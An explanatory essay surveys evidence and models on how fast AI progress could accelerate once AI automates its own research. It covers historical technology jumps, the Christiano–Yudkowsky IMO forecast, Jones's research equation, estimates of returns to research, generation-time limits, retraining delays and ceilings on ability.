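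How long this warning lasts depends on how quickly *k* rises. Governments would have time to react if it climbed from 0.5 to 1 over ten years, but not if it did so over a weekend. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. People took about 10,000 years, almost no time by the standards of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. The analogy can't settle the matter, because the physics of uranium doesn't show how fast AI researchers will approach the threshold.

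Even the atomic bomb's suddenness may have had more than one cause. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* records a dispute in which one writer warns against attributing it entirely to the physics of a chain reaction, since the builders also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production. The other writer suspects that people choose time windows and measures that make history look smooth.

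### Aircraft

The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but Yudkowsky points out that these were not machines that flew 80% slower, because a machine either flies or it doesn't.

The later history of flight is more informative, because it combines steady improvement with a jump. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wrights' 1903 aircraft could travel at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, but couldn't fly far enough to make the crossing. Speed and range both improved over the following years, and when a modified bomber crossed nonstop, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ship. That increase in crossing speed was equivalent to centuries of progress at the old rate. Yet records for airspeed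 itself contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976.

Anyone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted the change. AI could produce similar surprises. Suppose models get steadily better at long tasks but still need a person to check the results. Employers might keep nearly all their staff until the models are reliable enough to work unsupervised, then replace many workers at once. The change would look sudden to anyone who had tracked only employment and not the models' reliability.

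### Farming and industry

Hanson prefers precedents from economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacities: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Dozens of other factors appeared without doing so. The gains also spread more equally with each successive event, and Hanson thinks better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause of all three events. On this evidence, an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new factor, which probably wouldn't transform growth on its own or leave the benefits with one project.

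These transitions were still fast for their time, though. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains that each took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The shift to farming took a few millennia and the shift to industry a few centuries. Today's world economy doubles within a few decades, so a similar transition now would take much less time than that.

Yudkowsky complains that anyone can reach a preferred conclusion by choosing a suitable set of past events, which he calls "reference class tennis". He compares self-improving AI with the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human brains, so he expects a much sharper break. Hanson replies that he is claiming only a weak starting estimate, and that categories economists have used and tested deserve more trust than newly invented ones. That is reasonable, but three events are very few from which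 to infer a trend towards equality, and in one of them humans left every other species far behind.

### How often technologies jump

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), researchers looked for jumps across many technologies rather than relying on a handful of favourite examples. They gathered suspected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then found historical data for each. They measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

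The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. In 20 of the trends, they found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and in 15 there was a jump of at least 100 years. A departure from a patchy or erratic trend may mean little, so they also judged which jumps clearly broke the earlier pattern. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had a clear jump of at least 100 years. These jumps came from ten events, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile. The most dramatic was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

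The researchers picked these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit on how common large jumps are in similar technologies, not a probability that AI will jump. The results also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But their growth rate had been rising, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that includes that rise. Whether a new AI model is above trend also depends on which curve one uses.

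Jumps were most common in features such as ship size or building height, which are seldom the whole point of making something. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. Six trends came close to measuring what a product was for, and none of them contained a jump of 100 years. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother where people are directly trying to achieve it, although six trends is a small sample. The study's two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition accuracy, contained no jump of even ten years.

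A jump in AI could matter a great deal even if it were too small to meet the study's threshold. At the latest rate METR reports, a jump equal to one year of progress would turn a model that can do a week of a professional's work into one that can do ten weeks' worth.

### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before it was too late to matter. This was difficult because both expected ordinary-looking progress in the near term. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems.

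Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal there in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included the human time limits. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He was much less sure about lower medals, and guessed 20% for a bronze or silver.

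Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Under a simple rule, an observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability. If no AI won gold, the observer would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because they had given that outcome probabilities of 92% and 84%. Christiano later agreed with a commenter that the rule was too strong for forecasts neither man had thought much about.

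In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The deadline had caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes with his agreement.

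Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard take-off from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By his own standard, the result counts in Yudkowsky's favour. But he had also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend. An AI had also reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a visible intermediate step on the way to gold. The result is better evidence that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would become good at mathematics than that the improvement came in a jump.

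### What progress since 2020 supports

On standard tests, progress in AI has been very fast and mostly gradual. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, grew from seconds to hours over several generations of models, with many other systems in between. Almost every model had a slightly worse predecessor that people already used and paid for. Hanson describes Yudkowsky's scenario as a small project going from obscurity to superhuman AI within a weekend. That was a reasonable fear in 2008, but it now looks much less likely because training the best models takes vast numbers of chips and the companies that do it attract constant attention.

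Hanson's view has not held up perfectly either. A few general methods have worked for text, code and mathematics, whereas someone expecting progress to come from thousands of small insights might have predicted a different system for each. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that many abilities seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. A smooth average over dozens of tests can hide sudden gains in particular skills.

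Christiano's claim about the economy remains untested. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, as one would expect early in a gradual take-off, but Yudkowsky also predicts this for the whole period before a sudden one. Smooth test scores therefore support only half of Christiano's argument. They show that slightly weaker AI tends to come first, but not whether it will transform the world before something much stronger appears.

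The recent acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's models is harder to interpret. It is a steeper slope rather than a jump, but the two often occur together. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 technological trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

All of these trends come from a period when people still chose research directions, checked results and decided what to build next. Their work may have helped keep progress smooth. When people fill in for whatever AI does badly, an improvement in one AI skill adds only a little to the whole. Full automation would remove this effect. If AI takes over research a few tasks at a time over several years, progress should speed up visibly along the way, as in the calculation with *k*. But if the last few tasks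 matter most and AI learns them all at about the same time, a trend that has been smooth since 2020 could bend sharply within a few months.

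## Does each improvement in AI pay for the next?

Once AI does all AI research, progress speeds up only if AI's ability to solve research problems grows faster than the problems get harder. Most of the recent attempts to compare these two rates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

These attempts mainly concern a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code speed up AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software partly because, as Yudkowsky argued, software can be improved without waiting for new chip factories.

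### Jones's equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The two exponents, λ and β, largely determine how *A* grows.

The first, λ, allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

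The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls by about 24% every time technology doubles.

Growth can stay steady if the number of researchers rises fast enough for L^λ to keep up with A^β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this takes about 59% more researchers for each doubling of technology. With steady growth, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is called *r*, the returns to research effort. Here *r* is 1.5, so each doubling of the number of researchers brings one and a half doublings of technology.

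The level of technology depends on cumulative effort, because new work builds on all the work that came before. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain that 200 people supply twice as much cumulative effort in a year as 100 people. Doubling the number of people doesn't immediately double the level of technology.

### When AI supplies the researchers

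Full automation changes what *L* depends on. If AI does all the research, the size of the workforce is the amount of compute, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it:

L = CA

Chan and colleagues estimated how large an AI workforce OpenAI could run. The company has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI needed the same number for a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. If a software improvement then halved the compute needed for each token, the same chips could run the equivalent of 40 million.

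Substituting CA for *L* in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With δ and *C* fixed, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Because *r* is λ/β, growth accelerates only when *r* exceeds 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research about 1.52 times as productive. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by about 1.32. The growth rate ends up 15% higher, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the tenth takes 1.7. Progress is ten times faster after about three and a half years, or seven times the length of the first doubling. By then efficiency has risen 100,000-fold.

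Suppose λ is 0.3, so that researchers duplicate more of each other's work, and β is still 0.4. Doubling the workforce makes research only 1.23 times as productive, which is too little to offset the factor of 1.32. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 7% longer than the last. A 100,000-fold gain takes about 15 years, and by the end the growth rate has fallen to a third of its starting value.

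Thorstad cites world population as a case of rapid growth that stopped, and it also shows how such an acceleration can arise. Larger populations produced more ideas for better farming, which fed still larger populations. Davidson and colleagues note that population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960.

Nothing in the equation stops the acceleration. In the first example, efficiency becomes infinite in less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before then. The equation could still describe much of the process well.

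### Estimating *r* from past research

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate *r* from periods when people did the work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out several methods. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives *r* when both grow steadily. Statistical methods can give better estimates when there is enough data, and can also show how uncertain those estimates are.

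The results vary widely between fields. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in a database of academic publications. For output, they used existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had been improving. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it according to how well each value fits the data.

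Their central estimates of *r* ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report a range for each field that should contain the true value with 90% probability. For language models it was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. For the other two fields, the ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown.

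Ho and Whitfill also tried estimating *r* with data on OpenAI rather than counts of papers. From 2022 to 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They combined the two by giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the company's research budget, and found that research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year over the same period, which implies an *r* of about 0.96.

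One method puts language models well above the threshold and another puts them just below it, mostly because they measure research effort differently. The number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI's staff and computing budget, so counting papers makes each unit of effort appear to have produced more progress.

Other researchers have adjusted the historical estimates to account for factors they omit. According to Davidson and colleagues, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for *r* today, after allowing for the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden (2025) settled on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They raised the figure because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it partly because computing power is limited. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at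 about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

### From *r* to years of progress

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They averaged the central estimates from the three fields, getting λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

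This result depends heavily on an implausible value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill accept that such values are unrealistic and say the data are too poor to determine the two exponents separately, though they hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

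The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, has a default *r* of 1.25, not far below Chan and colleagues' value, but its exponents are much smaller. The table applies the same formula to three sets of values, each with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Values from | λ | β | *r* | Each doubling is shorter by | Pace is ten times higher after | Efficiency gain by then |
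|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| The worked example | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 13% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 5% | 75 months | about 3 trillion-fold |

The worked example has the highest *r*, but its speed-up takes nearly twice as long as the one in Chan and colleagues' calculation. With *GATE*'s values, a tenfold speed-up takes over six years and requires an enormous improvement in software. Progress accelerates in all three rows, but only the first row comes close to what people usually call an explosion.

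The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's training performance fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. Starting from that slower rate would make every time in the table twice as long. But the calculation begins at today's pace, and millions of new AI researchers would presumably speed up progress as soon as they started work.

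Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* takes this initial speed-up into account and includes a limit on how far software can improve, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

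The outcome depends on where in this range the limit falls. If software can improve only a millionfold, the limit allows the tenfold speed-up in the first two rows of the table but not the one in the third. If software can improve by a factor of 10^16, the limit allows all three.

### Why the estimates are weak

Even the basic claim that more research effort speeds up progress is hard to confirm from these data. Erdil and colleagues suggest a minimum test for any measure of effort: a model that uses it should fit the record of progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. Often no available measure passes. Research effort surely matters, so the data probably contain too little information to show its effect.

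Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for their three fields, with no year-by-year record. They therefore had to assume that progress was constant, though reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Computer chess has a much better record, because developers have updated the Stockfish program frequently since 2013. But Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and nobody knows whether chess is a good guide to AI research as a whole.

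It is also unclear whose work to count. Residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, came from computer vision and are now common in language models. Counting only language papers leaves out the people who developed residual connections, but adding every vision paper would bring in much irrelevant work. The OpenAI estimate ignores academic work, so it may be too low if, as Ho and Whitfill suspect, research effort has grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

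Another difficulty is that staff and compute grew together. If a company triples its chips while doubling its researchers, we can't tell from its records how much of the resulting progress it would have made with the extra researchers alone. In a software intelligence explosion, though, the AI workforce would grow while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues think the joint growth biases estimates of *r* upwards. Some of the best software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains unless developers have plenty of compute for training.

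This bias could be large enough to decide the question. Ho and Whitfill find that, under one simple assumption about how researchers and experiments combine, holding compute fixed cuts *r* to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Another assumption is that *r* stays constant. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find at a fixed rate, so each doubling of efficiency raises the difficulty of further progress by the same proportion. If researchers use up the best ideas, β may rise, which would lower *r*. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because AI will run into physical and computational limits. Davidson and colleagues describe accelerating growth as part of an S-shaped curve, which steepens and later levels off.

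Even a gradual fall in *r* would make a large difference. Suppose that λ stays at 0.6 while β starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.02 with each doubling of software efficiency. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient, but β has caught up with λ and progress stops accelerating, at about twice its original pace. If β had stayed at 0.4, the pace would by then be four times the original and still rising.

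The equation may also not hold when growth is this fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed it for an economy whose research workforce and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold. The equation implies that a thousandfold increase would make progress 63 times as fast if λ = 0.6 and about 16,000 times as fast if λ = 1.40. Neither figure accounts for discoveries that can't be made until others have been.

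### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the equation, AI improves by needing less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill make the similar point that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early model, would arguably have changed little.

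The available estimates of *r* for AI measure the efficiency of training a model, but the relevant quantity is the efficiency of running one. The substitution L = CA is exact when *A* is running efficiency, because halving the compute each copy uses doubles the number of copies. Doubling training efficiency instead gives a developer a better model from the same chips. To apply the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that this better model is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

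This could make *r* too low. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one exceptional researcher can, in which case a more capable AI contributes more than the equation accounts for. Ord adds that an AI workforce could choose between improving efficiency and improving intelligence, so a model that includes only efficiency gives a lower bound on what the workforce could achieve. That argument is sound if the values of λ and β are right, but it doesn't help if past growth in compute has inflated them.

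Ho and Whitfill also describe an effect in the opposite direction. If *A* measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, and the estimated *r* would be lower. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know how much research a smarter model adds compared with a larger number of models that are no smarter than before, and there is very little data on this.

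The historical record has so many biases of unknown size that it supports little more than the view that *r* is somewhere near 1. Davidson and colleagues' 50% seems a fair summary. The estimate for language models is the strongest evidence for a higher value, but it is also the estimate most likely to be biased by the rapid growth in compute.

### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by studying the loop as it works now, while people still do part of the research. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In their model, a gain in algorithmic efficiency changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find that idea. Progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips if a 1% gain in efficiency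 raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1% through these two effects combined.

Jones's equation is a special case. The direct effect is 1 − β, and under full automation the effect through AI researchers is λ. Their sum exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before. While people still do much of the work, the effect through AI researchers is weaker, so the sum can be below 1 now and rise above it later, as AI takes over more of the work.

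Using Epoch AI's index to measure AI capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest the gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. On this estimate, AI is already speeding up its own development, but not yet by enough to sustain the acceleration.

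The 9% figure is a rough average, and Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain per point has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe their numbers as a very loose first draft. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They see several ways an acceleration could fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

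## How short can each round of improvement become, and where would it stop?

For some values of λ and β, software in Jones's equation becomes infinitely efficient within a few years. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) reaches a similar result from simpler assumptions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI then takes over designing faster computers. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

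This makes the later rounds implausibly short. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes, and the AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and both become infinite at a finite date. Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) reduced this to one equation, in which the rate of growth equals the current level raised to some power. Starting from a level of 1, the level becomes infinite at time 1 if the exponent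 is 2, at time 10 if it is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01.

Jones's equation has the same form once AI does all the research, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent *r*, but the previous section used *r* for the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can show whether progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues' values give 1.39 for both, but only because their β is close to 1.

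### Why rounds that take time change the result

In these equations, each improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In reality, someone has to build, train or install the improved system first. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one turn of the loop takes. Similarly, if a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker that amplifies its signal, the feedback howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

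Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level *A*. Starting from 1, *A* rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. Three months later it is over ten trillion. In the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A² with time in units of three months, *A* reaches infinity after three months. With separate rounds, *A* always stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date and each added a finite amount.

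To reach infinity by a finite date, then, a loop has to complete infinitely many rounds by that date. Ord proves a theorem about when this happens. If T_n is the length of round *n* and ΔA_n is the gain from it, *A* becomes infinite in finite time if and only if:

Σ T_n converges and Σ ΔA_n diverges to +∞

All the rounds together must take a finite amount of time, while their total gain must grow without limit. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

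Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If the rounds last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, though the first million take only about 14 months. If round *n* instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many rounds fit into about eight years and five months.

Ord uses these two cases to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the 1/n loop, *A* would never become infinite even if each round multiplied it by 2^A, which quickly produces numbers too long to write down. In the 1/n^1.01 loop, *A* would become infinite even if round *n* added only 1/n.

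Doubling time can be misleading here because it depends on both the length of a round and the gain in that round. In the example with three-month rounds, *A* doubles more than 21 times during the sixth round, or about once every four days. The doubling time approaches zero even though each round still takes three months.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion with a continuous model in which better software joins the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, rules out infinite growth. But with a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would become 10,000-fold after 6.4 months and 100-million-fold after another 6.4. People living through this could hardly tell it from infinite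 growth. The result also assumes that every gain is delayed, so it doesn't apply if some improvements take effect at once.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In Jones's equation, any acceleration under full automation leads to infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that when each round of improvement takes time, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

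Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continues, the growth rate eventually passes that of any exponential curve. The measure is about 310 times its starting value after a year and about 81 million times after two years, but it is finite on every date. Ord describes the pattern with the formula e^(0.05t²), where *t* is in months. This curve rises even faster because the growth compounds continuously, but it is also finite for every *t*.

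So three months of rising growth rates would not show that AI was heading for a singularity. A measurement of the returns to research over a limited period would not show this either, because those returns could strengthen or weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. Crossing it would be evidence that the loop had become strong, but little evidence of how long it would stay strong.

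### From seconds to decades

Ord lists improvement loops with rounds of very different lengths. Within seconds, an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. A better method for the main training run takes months to produce a better model. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model will probably run out of useful changes. AI may greatly shorten the slower loops, but Ord expects each to have a minimum length.

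Progress could still be extremely fast at that minimum. If rounds can't take less than a week and each improves software by 10%, efficiency would eventually grow exponentially, by about 140-fold a year. Language models' efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, according to the estimate Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. Because the speed of progress depends so much on generation time, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report theirs.

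### Would retraining block an explosion?

The main training run is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds in software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts its length at about three months. If each new generation of AI needs a run that long, even fully automated research can't produce one every week.

Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided its chips can work efficiently on the shorter schedule. Forethought's rough central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses entirely to halve the length of the run, so acceleration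 takes about 20% longer.

Retraining makes more difference to extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it now doubles with every two.

The delay is also much longer if training runs are still long when AI suddenly takes over all the research. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet, in which software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 when full automation begins. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model. In reality, it would reach some other limit first.

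| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

These figures may be too low for a company that has to start from scratch, because the developer in the spreadsheet trains its model continuously and keeps the benefit of all earlier training. But a developer that had been automating research gradually would probably have shortened its runs well before automation was complete.

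Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how shorter runs could add up. If the first run takes two months and each run is 10% shorter than the one before, the total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If each is 25% shorter, the total never exceeds eight months. Such a series meets Ord's Zeno condition only if the runs can keep shrinking forever. With 10% cuts, a two-month run is down to a week after about 20 rounds and to an hour after about 70. Even a one-day minimum would stop the runs from shrinking further.

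Companies could also improve a model without repeating the main training run. They can give it further training on particular tasks (post-training) or better instructions and tools. Eth and Davidson note that post-training has usually been much shorter than the main run, though it is becoming longer and more important. Companies could fit many short rounds of post-training between main runs. The gains might shrink quickly if the underlying model stays the same, much as they would for an agent that can change only its scaffold.

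Retraining therefore seems more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or post-training brings large gains. Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation and found that the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year changed by only about one percentage point. In their model, retraining makes both accelerations and slowdowns more gradual.

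### Ceilings on ability

Even the best possible reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic events far ahead. Ord lists several lower ceilings that an AI might hit first:

- the most intelligence that any system could get from the available energy and matter
- the best performance that silicon chips can give, which may be far below what physics allows
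- the best performance that neural networks can give, which may be far below that of some other kind of algorithm
- training data that contains too little about some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words
- weaknesses in the first self-improving systems that stop them before they reach any of the other ceilings.

Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and an AI that had finished improving itself might still be far from perfectly rational.

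Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. They start by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 computer operations over 30 years. If training the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10^28, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently, though Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They then add 4 to 10 factors of ten for ways to improve on human learning. For example, an AI could study far more material than a person could in a lifetime, and copies of it could share what they know directly.

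Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. It also goes far beyond what developers have achieved. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen roughly 700-fold since 2019, which is less than three factors of ten.

It may be hard to overcome the limits of training data by thinking faster. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compares a superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but lacks the experience to run Apple. Many copies could pool their experience, but none could learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord guesses that reaching a senior level could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Lack of experience would probably hold back AI research less than management or politics, since an AI researcher can run its own experiments.

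### A four-phase explosion

If generation time has a minimum and ability has a maximum, an explosion could slow down twice. Ord finds the following course quite plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generation times fall towards machine speed, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
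4. Ability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

As a made-up example, suppose efficiency doubles every nine months in the first phase and every month in the third. A year of the first phase then multiplies efficiency by about 2.5, and a year of the third by about 4,000.

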